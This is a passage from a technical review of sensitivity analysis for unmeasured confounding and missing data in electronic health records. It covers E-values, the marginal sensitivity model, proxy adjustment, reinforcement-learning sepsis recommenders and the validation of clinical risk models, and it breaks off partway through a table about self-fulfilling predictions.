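The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, compares a patient's true odds of treatment with the odds estimated from the record:

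1/Λ ≤ [P(A = 1 | X, U) / P(A = 0 | X, U)] ÷ [P(A = 1 | X) / P(A = 0 | X)] ≤ Λ

Λ is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving treatment A, given the recorded features X and the unmeasured confounder U, can differ from the odds given X alone. Λ = 1 means no unmeasured confounding. Some papers call this parameter Γ, but Rosenbaum's Γ is on a different scale. Doctors treat half of the 1,000 patients, so the odds estimated from the record are 1. The true odds are 4 for a severe patient and 1/4 for a mild one, so Λ is 4. Rosenbaum's Γ is the ratio of the severe patient's odds to the mild patient's, which is 16.

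*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) restates the model in terms of outcomes, which makes it easy to apply here. With Λ = 4, the untreated patients' death rate if they had been treated lies between a quarter of the treated patients' 17% and four times it, or 4% to 68%. Averaging this range with the treated patients' 17% gives a death rate of 11% to 43% if everyone received treatment. The same calculation gives 10% to 40% if nobody did. The true rates, 12.5% and 25%, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap almost completely. Even a Λ slightly above 1.06 leaves the direction of the effect in doubt.

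Baitairian and colleagues extend the method to survival times, but they have to assume that the unmeasured confounder does not influence when patients leave the records.

### Shares of variation and differences in risk

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is for linear regression. It measures a confounder by the share of the remaining variation that it explains, once the model has accounted for the recorded features. If t is the treatment coefficient divided by its standard error, and df is the number of patients minus the number of fitted coefficients, then

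f² = t²/df and robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With t = 4 and df = 1,000, the robustness value is 0.12. A confounder that explains 12% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would reduce the estimated effect to zero, and one that explains less than 12% of each could not. A confounder that explains less than 12% of one can still erase the effect if it explains enough of the other. Among the 1,000 patients, severity explains 6% of the variation in deaths but 36% of the variation in treatment. A confounder with those two shares would more than erase an effect with t = 4.

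Clinicians often care about extra deaths per 100 patients, and an effect may become too small to matter to them before it reaches zero. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026) examines right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to measure pressures. Of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 had the procedure. After adjustment for recorded features, there were 6.3 more deaths per 100 patients in the first 30 days among those who had it (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.9). Hait then supposed that an unmeasured yes-or-no confounder was more common among these patients, and calculated how strongly it would have to be associated with death to overturn the result.

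| Confounder present (procedure / no procedure) | Odds ratio that leaves 2 extra deaths per 100 | Odds ratio that leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% | 14 | about 700 |
| 40% / 20% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% / 20% | 2.3 | 3.4 |

How strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be depends greatly on how unevenly it is spread, and a single E-value does not show this. The threshold of two deaths per 100 was only an illustration, but it shows that a confounder can make an effect too small to matter in practice even when it is much too weak to eliminate it.

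Hait's software also offers a simpler correction:

corrected risk difference = observed difference − δ × (p₁ − p₀)

Here δ is the average amount by which the confounder raises the risk, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of treated and untreated patients who have it. Severity raises the risk of death by 30 percentage points without treatment and 15 with it, so δ is 22.5 points. The corrected difference is 1 − 22.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −12.5 points, which equals the true effect. This correction requires knowing how common and how harmful the confounder is, and a hospital that hasn't recorded severity lacks that information.

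### The dispute over the E-value

The E-value depends only on the estimated effect, so it contains no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are likely to be. Two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for thirty risk factors and the other for two. VanderWeele and Ding accept this. They say readers must judge the E-value against what the study already adjusted for, and they deliberately offer no cut-off.

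Researchers interpret similar E-values differently. VanderWeele and Ding took an E-value of 1.8 as a sign of weak evidence in the leukaemia example. Xiang and colleagues list a study of weight loss and back pain in which researchers called E-values of 1.32 to 1.92 moderately robust. In another study on their list, of smoking and lung scarring, the researchers found it implausible that confounding could explain associations with E-values as low as 1.83. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia*, a cohort study of older pregnant women, also describes an E-value of 1.73 as moderately robust.

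E-values are easy to calculate. Xiang and colleagues gave four chatbots the details of four published studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all eleven E-values correctly without being shown the formula. But for an E-value of 1.32, Claude described it as "highly likely" that confounding could explain the result, while ChatGPT described it as only possible.

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum worry that such automation lets researchers avoid thinking hard about confounding. They also point out that other biases can undermine a result with a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding had already said that the E-value does not cover measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting. This is a serious gap for health records, because a missing or badly defined outcome can distort a treatment effect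 even without a confounder.

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) surveyed 516 E-values reported in 87 papers by the end of 2018. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results. Only 34 named a specific confounder that they had not accounted for, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. Papers that dismissed confounding had E-values in a similar range to those that took it seriously.

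The survey also covered 69 comparison papers from the same journals that did not report E-values, and 52 of them did not discuss unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, cite this in defence of E-values, because papers without them often do not address the problem. They suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when these are large, and want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study. They also ask researchers to name the likely confounders, report the E-value for the confidence interval, and compare it with the strength of known risk factors. They say that even a large E-value is little evidence of causation if a study omits several important confounders.

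The two sides therefore agree on most of what a careful analysis would contain. They disagree about whether having an easily calculated number leads researchers to do such an analysis or to report the number instead. The survey suggests that before 2019 researchers often reported the number instead.

A more technical objection is that the bounding factor can produce ranges that include logically impossible values, as Balgi, Braun and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows*. Suppose half of a group received treatment, and 40% of the treated and 20% of the untreated died. In the best case for the treatment, it would have saved every untreated patient, and every treated patient would have died without it. The death rate would then be 20% if everyone had treatment and 60% if nobody did, so the risk ratio cannot be below 0.33.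 Yet with both confounder ratios set to 20, the bounding factor allows a risk ratio of 0.19. This matters only for very strong confounders. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* derives a region in which the bounds are exact.

### Comparison with measured covariates

Researchers often judge whether a confounder of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with the risk factors they measured, which is called benchmarking. In the catheterisation data, the adjusted odds ratios between measured yes-or-no factors and death ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4, far below the 3.4 in the middle row of the table. Hait also estimated the effect of a hidden confounder as common in each group, and as strongly associated with death, as one of these measured factors. A confounder matching the most influential of these, a main diagnosis of chronic obstructive lung disease, would reduce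 the 6.3 extra deaths only to 5.8.

Randomised trials don't support the result, even though it looks robust by this standard. In 2005, Shah, Hasselblad and colleagues pooled 13 trials of the catheter with 5,051 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). Hait's adjusted risks correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.3. The trials included different kinds of patients, so the comparison isn't exact, but unmeasured confounding probably explains at least part of the difference. Hait presents the analysis as a software demonstration and calls the benchmarking informal.

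Benchmarking assumes that the missing confounder is no stronger than the recorded ones. In a hospital, the missing one may be the doctor's overall impression of the patient, which combines many signs and directly determines the treatment. Several weak confounders can also add up to a strong one.

In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) simulated two studies with almost the same estimated effect and robustness values of 0.833 and 0.838. In one study, the treatment followed a recorded covariate much more closely. If that covariate is only an imperfect measure of the real confounder, that study is more vulnerable, but the robustness value does not reflect this.

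For a recorded proxy X that equals the confounder U plus random error, they show that a linear regression of the outcome on A and X has

bias = γ × Var(error) × b / (remaining variance of A)

where γ is the effect of U on the outcome, b is the slope when A is regressed on X, and the remaining variance of A is the part that X does not explain. Suppose γ is 1, U and A each have a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.5. If b is 0.2, the bias is 0.11. If b is 0.5, it rises to 0.40, although the proxy is just as accurate as before.

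They apply this to smoking, which has become more closely tied to poverty in the United States. Models that predicted who smoked from age, race, education and poverty had AUROCs of 0.61 for men and 0.65 for women in the early 1970s, and about 0.70 for both in 2015–16. Studies of smoking based on recent data may therefore be more sensitive to errors in measuring social disadvantage. A hospital protocol that ties treatment closely to a recorded severity score could have the same effect. The formula assumes that the proxy and the treatment have no common cause other than U, so it can be used to flag possible bias but not to correct for it.

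### Negative controls and probabilistic bias analysis

Researchers can use negative controls to look for traces of confounding in the data. In *Machine learning for improving high-dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies*, Wyss, Yanover and colleagues define these as exposure-outcome pairs with no known causal link. If the analysis finds an association anyway, something has biased it.

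Suppose that 30% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild patients in the example arrived by ambulance. Then 26% of treated patients and 14% of untreated patients arrived that way, a ratio of 1.9. The treatment cannot have caused an ambulance ride that came before it, so the groups differed from the start. Equal shares would be less informative, because a confounder might affect treatment and death without affecting how patients travel. Positive controls, which require a known true effect, are harder to find because such effects are rarely known precisely.

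A study can have a reassuring E-value and still fail a placebo test. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (Patra, 2026) adapted a heart-risk calculation to predict the effect of lowering blood pressure, using data on 4,240 people from the Framingham study. Lowering systolic pressure by 20 mmHg reduced the estimated ten-year risk by 3.4 percentage points, and the lower E-value was 2.18. But one of the placebo tests found an association between blood glucose and smoking that should not have been there. Patra attributes it to shared habits and metabolic traits missing from the causal diagram. The failure was marginal (p = 0.048) and did not involve blood pressure, so it casts some doubt on the diagram but does not show how wrong the estimate is.

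Probabilistic bias analysis replaces a single guess about the confounder with a range of guesses:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each unknown, such as how common the confounder is in each group and how much it raises the risk.
2. Draw one value from each distribution and correct the estimate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the spread of the corrected estimates.

Suppose experienced doctors believe that 60% to 90% of the treated patients and 10% to 40% of the untreated ones were severely ill, and that severity raises the risk of death by 10 to 35 points. If we draw values at random from these ranges, with every value equally likely, the correction formula above gives an average of about 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients with treatment, and between 3 and 20 fewer in 95% of draws. A full analysis would also account for sampling error. This interval is much more informative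 than an E-value of 1.32, but the extra information comes from the doctors' beliefs. If they are wrong about who was severely ill, the interval will be wrong too, and taking more draws will not correct it.

### Treatment advice learned from records

This kind of analysis matters most for treatment recommenders. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, the AI Clinician. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of searching for the sequence of actions with the best expected outcome. The researchers divided patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 combinations. The system recommends one combination every four hours.

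The researchers developed the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 from another database. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system recommended. The researchers built 500 candidate models from different random splits of the data and chose among them using a cautious estimate of each one's benefit. These checks address chance and overfitting, but they don't show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the result.

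For example, a recommender might advise against treatment for all 1,000 patients. Among patients whose doctors agreed with it, 16% died, compared with 17% of those whose doctors disagreed. Judged by agreement, the recommender looks slightly better than the doctors, but following it for every patient would raise deaths from 165 to 250.

Repeated decisions make unmeasured confounding a bigger problem. Researchers test a new policy on old records with inverse probability weights. They multiply these weights across all of a patient's decisions, and a yes-or-no decision every four hours for three days makes 18. If unrecorded information shifts the odds of treatment by only 10% each time, the patient's final weight could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6.

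In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked two related questions. They asked whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and how many patients received treatment close to what the new policy recommended. That year, Jeter, Josef and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment, after examining its advice for individual patients.

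On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two large trials have compared restricted fluids with more generous fluids in sepsis. In the CLASSIC trial of 2022, 42.3% of patients with restricted fluids and 42.1% of those with standard care died within 90 days. In the CLOVERS trial of 2023, which combined restricted fluids with earlier vasopressors, 90-day mortality was 14.0% with this approach and 14.9% with more generous fluids. These results do not suggest that a general shift toward less fluid and more vasopressor saves many lives, but neither trial tested the AI Clinician's individual recommendations, which might still help some patients.

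*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) is a newer study that is easier to assess because its question is narrower. The researchers used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. They derived it from 3,608 patients in California and tested it in other datasets, including 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would have started it earlier and at lower norepinephrine doses. When doctors' decisions resembled the rule, the adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

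The result was consistent across the external datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the same confounder could be present in every hospital. The abstract gives no E-value, though a reader can estimate one. Death is common in septic shock, and for common outcomes Inoue and colleagues recommend taking the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. That gives a risk ratio of 0.90 and an E-value of 1.46, or 1.27 for the confidence limit nearest to 1. A confounder much weaker than severity in the 1,000-patient example could therefore explain the whole association. For instance, a decision to limit life support could easily affect both the choice of drugs and the chance of survival.

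Trials of vasopressin leave the question open. In the VASST trial of 2008, with 778 patients, 35.4% of those on vasopressin and 39.3% of those on norepinephrine alone died within 28 days, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger among patients who started on lower norepinephrine doses, 26.5% against 35.7%, which fits the rule but comes from a subgroup. The VANISH trial of 2016 compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine in 409 patients and found mortality of 30.9% with vasopressin and 27.5% with norepinephrine. Neither trial tested the rule. The rule is a reasonable candidate for a randomised trial, but the evidence from records is too fragile to justify giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients.

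### Can thousands of recorded variables stand in for a missing one?

A record that omits severity may still contain proxies for it, because sicker patients take more drugs, have more diagnoses and get more tests. Wyss and colleagues give the example of donepezil, a dementia drug. An insurance database may not record memory problems, but a donepezil prescription is strong evidence of them. Proxy adjustment uses large numbers of such proxies together in place of the missing confounder.

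Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for indirectly measured confounding using large-scale propensity score*, describe when recorded data can be used to remove bias from a confounder that wasn't measured directly. They estimate each patient's probability of treatment (the propensity score) from every item recorded before treatment, rather than from hand-picked confounders, and then compare patients with similar scores. This removes the bias completely if the recorded items "pinpoint" the hidden confounder, meaning that they determine its value exactly, even if the formula linking them is unknown.

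Real proxies are less exact. Suppose the 1,000 patients' records contain a yes-or-no marker of severity, and the analyst adjusts for it:

| Marker used for adjustment | Estimated risk ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.06 |
| Arrival by ambulance | 1.02 |
| Marker correct for 80% of patients | 0.86 |
| Marker correct for 95% of patients | 0.61 |
| Severity itself | 0.50 |

Adjusting for each marker moves the estimate toward the truth, but even a marker that is right for 95% of patients leaves some of the bias. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adjusting for a noisy proxy gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth. One condition is that errors in the proxy are unrelated to treatment and outcome. In their simulations, the extra variables helped less as their link to the hidden confounder weakened, and eventually did not help at all.

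They also tested the method on real records by hiding a known confounder. They compared two blood-pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril, using records with more than 60,000 covariates, then removed everything related to type 2 diabetes. Removing the diabetes data moved the hazard ratio for chronic kidney disease from 0.86 to 0.77 when they adjusted for a hand-picked list of confounders, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 when they adjusted for all available covariates. In earlier work on similar drugs, researchers adjusted for about 60,000 covariates but not blood pressure, and found that blood pressure was still nearly balanced between the groups.

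These results are encouraging, but the confidence intervals overlap. Diabetes is also an easy case because it is chronic and leaves years of visits, prescriptions and complications in the record. A patient's grey colour or laboured breathing an hour before treatment may go almost entirely unrecorded. Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion might help, if they came before the treatment decision.

Adding variables can also do harm. Wyss and colleagues cite studies in which automatically selected proxies made no difference or made the estimates worse. A variable that influences treatment but not the outcome, such as one doctor's preference for a drug, makes estimates less precise and can amplify the bias from remaining confounders. With many variables, the model may also predict treatment so well that few treated patients have comparable untreated ones. When outcomes are rare, the estimate can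 depend heavily on how many proxies the researchers include.

Wyss and colleagues think that free-text notes, where clinicians describe symptoms, disease stage and how well a patient can function, hold the most information that is not yet being used. Standard proxy methods use only coded data, and researchers still know little about how much the notes would improve them. For now, Wyss and colleagues recommend combining proxy adjustment with negative controls and a bias analysis, because nobody can be certain how much of the missing confounder the proxies have captured.

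## How should a risk model be tested against missing data and hidden variables?

A hospital needs to know whether a risk score's accuracy depends on gaps in the records or on something nobody recorded. E-values and proxy adjustment don't apply here, because they test an estimated treatment effect and a risk score doesn't contain one. The published standards for risk models cover only part of what the hospital needs to know.

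### What the standards require

The main reporting guideline, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is a checklist of 27 items with 52 sub-items. Researchers should report how much data was missing, how they handled it, and what a hospital should do when an input is unavailable. They should also define the outcome and every predictor, say how and when they measured each, and describe the treatments patients received. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds the number of missing values for each predictor, the assumed reason they are missing, and any treatment between prediction and outcome that could have changed the risk.

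TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, not quality, so a study that dropped every incomplete record can comply by saying it did. For judging quality, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers check, for example, whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used, whether researchers assessed outcomes the same way for all participants, and whether they handled missing or censored data appropriately.

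Neither checklist mentions unmeasured confounding or requires a sensitivity analysis for missing data. Leaving out confounding is defensible for models that forecast risk under current care, because those forecasts can be correct without causal assumptions. It is a gap for models that guide treatment, where the closest substitute is the item on treatments received. Leaving out the sensitivity analysis is harder to defend, because a wrong assumption about missing outcomes can make any risk model look better calibrated than it is. *Development of guidelines to reduce, handle and report missing data*, a stricter guideline written for palliative care trials, recommends reporting the assumed missing-data mechanism, the reasons for assuming it, and the results of sensitivity analyses.

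Reviews suggest that even the basic items are often absent:

- Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, reviewed 117 studies. Only four reported why data were missing before deciding how to handle the gaps.
- *Risk prediction models for hepatic encephalopathy following TIPS* covers 24 studies of a brain complication that can follow a liver procedure. Ten dropped incomplete records, one used multiple imputation, and the rest didn't report a method. Four used predictors that were not all available when a doctor would need the prediction.
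- *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* covers 61 studies of patients' questionnaire answers, not risk models. Eighteen considered that data might be missing not at random (MNAR), but 13 of those did so only informally, for example by stating that the gaps were probably not random.

Many of the reviewed studies predate the current checklists, so these figures describe common practice rather than a refusal to follow the new guidance. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because a full PROBAST+AI assessment of its studies would mostly have measured underreporting.

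Comparing several ways of handling missing data is a useful start. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) could not tell why some women with breast cancer had no recorded progesterone receptor status. The pathologist might have found the sample ambiguous, or someone might have forgotten to enter the result. The team tried imputation and tree models that accept missing values, and performance hardly changed. That is reassuring, but neither method shows what would happen if the missing values differed from the recorded ones by a specified amount.

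### Delta adjustment and tipping points

Delta adjustment does this by adding a fixed amount, δ, to what the analyst would otherwise assume about the missing values. For missing outcomes, it works as follows:

1. Estimate each patient's risk from the recorded features, using patients with known outcomes. This is the usual assumption that data are missing at random (MAR).
2. For patients with a missing outcome, add δ to the log-odds of that risk.
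3. Draw an outcome for each of them from the shifted risk, and calculate calibration and AUROC for all patients together. Repeat the draws and average the results.
4. Repeat the whole procedure for a range of δ, including negative values if patients may have dropped out because they recovered.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a risk score, and outcomes are missing for 200 of them. Among the other 800, 10% had the outcome. If the 200 have the same risk as the rest, the overall risk is 10%. If their risk is 30%, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

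To calculate the effect on calibration and AUROC, the analyst must also decide which of the patients with missing data had the extra outcomes. Suppose the model predicts a 5% risk for 800 of the 1,000 patients and a 30% risk for the other 200, and a fifth of the outcomes are missing in each group. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for the patients whose outcomes are known.

| Assumption about the 200 missing outcomes | Overall risk | Observed ÷ predicted | Calibration slope | AUROC |
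|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as similar patients (δ = 0) | 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Odds 4.9 times as high (δ = 1.6) | 14% | 1.4 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 30% risk, whatever the model predicted | 14% | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The last two rows both have 60 outcomes among the missing patients. With a single δ, about 27 of the 60 occur in the small high-risk group, so the model still ranks patients fairly well. In the last row, 48 of the 60 occur in patients the model had classified as low-risk. A single δ is enough to test the average prediction, but it can make the ranking look more robust than it is. To test AUROC, the analyst should let δ differ between risk groups.

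A tipping-point analysis looks for the smallest shift in assumptions about the missing data that would change a decision. Suppose the hospital decides in advance to reject the model if outcomes exceed predictions by more than 20%. The model predicts 100 outcomes, so the limit is 120. The hospital has already recorded 80, so the total would reach the limit if 40 of the 200 patients with missing data had the outcome. Their risk would then be 20%, twice that of patients with known outcomes.

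The calculation can't show whether 20% is plausible, because that depends on why the patients are missing. It probably is if they went to a hospice, but probably not if they moved house. The hospital could also trace a random 50 of them. If five had the outcome, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. That interval includes the 20% tipping point, so the hospital would need to trace more patients before ruling it out.

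For missing predictors, the analyst adds δ to the imputed values instead, for example by assuming that untested patients' lactate is 1 mmol/L higher than the imputation suggests. If the outcomes are known, the hospital can already measure how accurate the model is with the current missing data. The analyst can use the shifted values to estimate how the model's predictions might change if staff began to measure lactate in everyone. If each extra 1 mmol/L multiplies the odds of death by 1.65, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 15%.

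### Removing inputs

Delta adjustment deals with values that somebody could have recorded, but other hidden variables, such as a doctor's suspicion, may have no field in the record. Developers can look for their influence by changing the model's inputs, patients or outcomes and measuring how much its accuracy changes.

One way to test a risk model is to retrain it without inputs that clinicians initiate, such as non-routine test orders. Lübberstedt and colleagues removed such inputs before training their model, which predicts complications in cancer patients in Munich, by cutting 272 kinds of laboratory test to 39 that doctors order routinely. But they did not report a version trained on all 272, so their study can't show how much accuracy the other tests would have added.

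Their results show why the developer has to retrain the model instead of just blanking an input. When they blanked age in the finished model, its AUROC for cardiovascular disease fell more than when they blanked any other single input. But when they retrained the model without age, its typical AUROC changed by only 0.004, probably because other inputs, such as estimates of kidney function calculated partly from age, could take its place. Removing age lowered AUROC more elsewhere, by 0.013 in an American hospital database and by 0.024 in a registry that lacks those kidney estimates.

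A model can stay accurate without data on test orders and still rely on clinicians' suspicion that a patient is ill. It may infer that suspicion from other records, such as how often a nurse takes the patient's blood pressure.

The opposite test is to train a model on the pattern of measurement alone. In the Munich study, described earlier, the pattern-only model achieved nearly two thirds of the full model's improvement in AUROC over guessing. Sicker patients have both more tests and worse results, so the pattern and the values carry overlapping information, and the patients' physiology should not be credited with only the remaining third. The lower AUROC after the researchers shuffled the laboratory values doesn't measure the pattern's contribution either, because the full model had learned to rely on the values and shuffled ones could mislead it.

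A pattern-only model with an AUROC near 0.5 would be strong evidence that the amount of testing predicts little by itself, but the test results could still reflect something besides the disease, such as treatment. Lübberstedt and colleagues gave their model no information about treatment and acknowledge that some of the associations it learned may be treatment effects.

### Holding out sites and periods

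Testing a model on a hospital left out of its training data checks it against many hidden variables at once, including ordering habits, equipment and coding. Lübberstedt and colleagues did not retrain their model before testing it on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and CoMMpass, a registry of patients with newly diagnosed myeloma.

| AUROC | Munich | MIMIC-IV | CoMMpass |
|---|---|---|---|
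| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bacterial infection | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infection | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

A hospital could reasonably test the kidney predictions further, but the infection predictions are close to guessing in Boston. The test doesn't show why, because German and American hospitals code infections differently and their patients also differ. The model also lost its advantage over gradient-boosted trees, a simpler method. Averaged over individual diagnoses, its AUROC was 0.024 higher than theirs in Munich, but both had an AUROC of 0.626 on MIMIC-IV, the Boston data.

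Testing a model on new patients is more demanding when they differ more from the patients it was trained on. Pilgram and colleagues trained models of five-year survival on women from one breast cancer trial. The best models had an average calibration error of 0.7 percentage points or less, compared with 4.2 for an existing tool, PREDICT v3 (not the New Zealand heart model). The improvement held up in an American registry of 27,064 women, but the researchers had selected those women to match the trial's entry criteria. The models generalised poorly to another trial, whose 3,825 patients had quite different characteristics. If the researchers had tested the models only on the registry, the models would have seemed to generalise much better than they do.

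To hold out a period, the developer trains the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. Reporting accuracy separately for each period isn't enough. Lübberstedt and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.72 before 2013, 0.66 from 2013 to 2018, and 0.75 from 2019 onwards, but they had split patients into training and test sets at random, so the training data included every period. The result suggests that 26 years of changing practice did not severely reduce the model's accuracy, though it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in years outside its training data. Even a proper test on later patients can't show how the model will perform after future changes.

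### Imitating a new protocol

A hospital planning to reduce testing can simulate the change by deleting results from past records and running the model again. The deletions should follow the planned rule, such as no routine blood tests at night, because random deletions would simulate a faulty computer link instead. In the earlier lactate example, the model associated a missing result with good health and gave untested patients a 2% risk. If a shortage stopped all lactate testing, the model would predict 20 deaths among 1,000 patients instead of 60.

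The simulation can include the software that fills in missing values. When Lübberstedt and colleagues kept their prediction model but replaced their imputation model, the average AUROC over eight groups of complications fell from 0.701 to 0.680 with the last recorded value and to 0.676 with medians. The analyst should also count the patients for whom a model returns no answer. PREDICT v3 gave no valid prediction for about a quarter of the women in Pilgram and colleagues' training trial because of missing information, and an AUROC calculated on the rest would not reflect this.

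More testing is harder to simulate, because nobody knows what the extra tests would have found. The hospital can test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally leave untested, then run the model with and without the extra results. In the lactate example, this would reveal the excess in predicted deaths, 102 instead of 60, before the protocol started.

If predictions stay accurate in such a simulation, the model can probably tolerate the change in its inputs. But a new protocol may also change treatment. Doctors who see more high lactate results may give more fluids, and past records can't show how that would affect patients.

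### Changing the outcome

The analyst can test the same predictions against another reasonable definition of the outcome, as Dutta and colleagues did for sepsis. If the AUROC barely changes, the choice between those definitions has little effect on how well the model ranks patients by risk. But the predicted percentages can still be wrong if one definition counts twice as many cases as another.

A narrower check is whether incomplete follow-up affects the result. In the Munich study, 34% of the test records came from patients who were alive at their last contact but had less than two years of follow-up, so some "no" labels could have been wrong. When the researchers excluded "no" labels without complete follow-up, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.764. Short follow-up had therefore not inflated the model's apparent ranking ability. This check can't find complications doctors never diagnosed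 or coded, because those are missing from every version of the outcome.

### Searching for the worst-performing subgroup

A model can perform well on average but badly for a particular group. Most studies check this by comparing a few groups chosen in advance, such as men and women. In the Munich study, the AUROC was 0.721 for women and 0.678 for men, but 0.740 for everyone together. Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model gets some of its accuracy from differences between the sexes. Similarly, predictions of metastatic disease had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but only 0.61 among myeloma patients and 0.64 among ovarian cancer patients. Metastases are much more common in ovarian cancer, so the model gains accuracy by telling the two cancers apart, much as the X-ray models did by recognising the hospital. That doesn't help a doctor who already knows which cancer her patient has, so for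 her the lower AUROC within that cancer is the relevant one.

An analyst can search many patient groups for poor performance by fitting a small decision tree to the model's errors on half of the test patients. The tree might identify, for example, men over 80 with few previous visits. The analyst then measures the model's accuracy for that group in the other half. This second step is essential because some groups will look bad by chance. If an analyst checks 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model works equally well in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different.

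Performance estimates for small groups can be unreliable. For myelodysplastic syndromes, a type of bone marrow disease, the Munich model had an AUROC of 0.93 in ovarian cancer and 0.50 in myeloma. All the positive test records came from four patients, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the model fails in myeloma. The 95% confidence interval for the two cancers combined was 0.43 to 0.99, which is too wide to conclude anything.

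If the search finds no group with poor predictions, the model probably has no large weakness in groups that are big enough to test and that the recorded features can describe. Its predictions could still be badly wrong for patients who are severely ill in a way that nobody recorded.

### Bounding what-if predictions

When a risk model predicts what would happen without treatment, the analyst can adapt the marginal sensitivity model from the previous section. Its parameter Λ limits how far an unrecorded factor can shift a patient's odds of treatment.

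In the example of 1,000 patients with unrecorded severity, each value of Λ gives a range of possible death rates if nobody is treated. The table compares these ranges with the 25% risk that a correct model predicts for every patient and the 16% that a confounded model predicts.

| Λ | Possible death rate if nobody is treated | Possible ÷ predicted, 25% model | Possible ÷ predicted, 16% model |
|---|---|---|---|
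| 1 | 16% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12% to 24% | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 1.50 |
| 4 | 10% to 40% | 0.40 to 1.60 | 0.63 to 2.50 |

A model passes if its range includes 1. Both models pass at the true Λ in this example, which is 4, so the test can't identify the correct one. An analyst who assumed that Λ was at most 2 would reject the correct model and keep the confounded one. The test is more useful for rejecting extreme predictions. A predicted risk of 50% without treatment would be right only if 84% of the 500 treated patients would have died without it, compared with the 16% of untreated patients who died. That requires a Λ of at least 84 ÷ 16, or 5.25. Doctors may be able to say whether anything they didn't record could have influenced their choices that strongly.

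## Can an accurate model harm patients?

Past records usually show what happened to patients before anyone acted on a model's predictions. Once a hospital starts using the model, its predictions can change patients' treatment and therefore their outcomes, which then enter the record as evidence of the model's accuracy.

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes that outcome less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the rain, with a forecast that the oil price will rise by $20, which leads people to buy oil and may push the price up further.

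### More deaths and a higher AUROC

Suppose a hospital treats all 2,000 patients with some disease. Half of them have a 50% risk of death with treatment and a 70% risk without it. The other half have a 20% risk with treatment. A model correctly predicts both groups' risks with treatment. Because the treatment is scarce and burdensome, the hospital decides to stop giving it to patients with a predicted risk above 40%, wrongly assuming that it can do little for them.

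| | Everyone treated | High-risk patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
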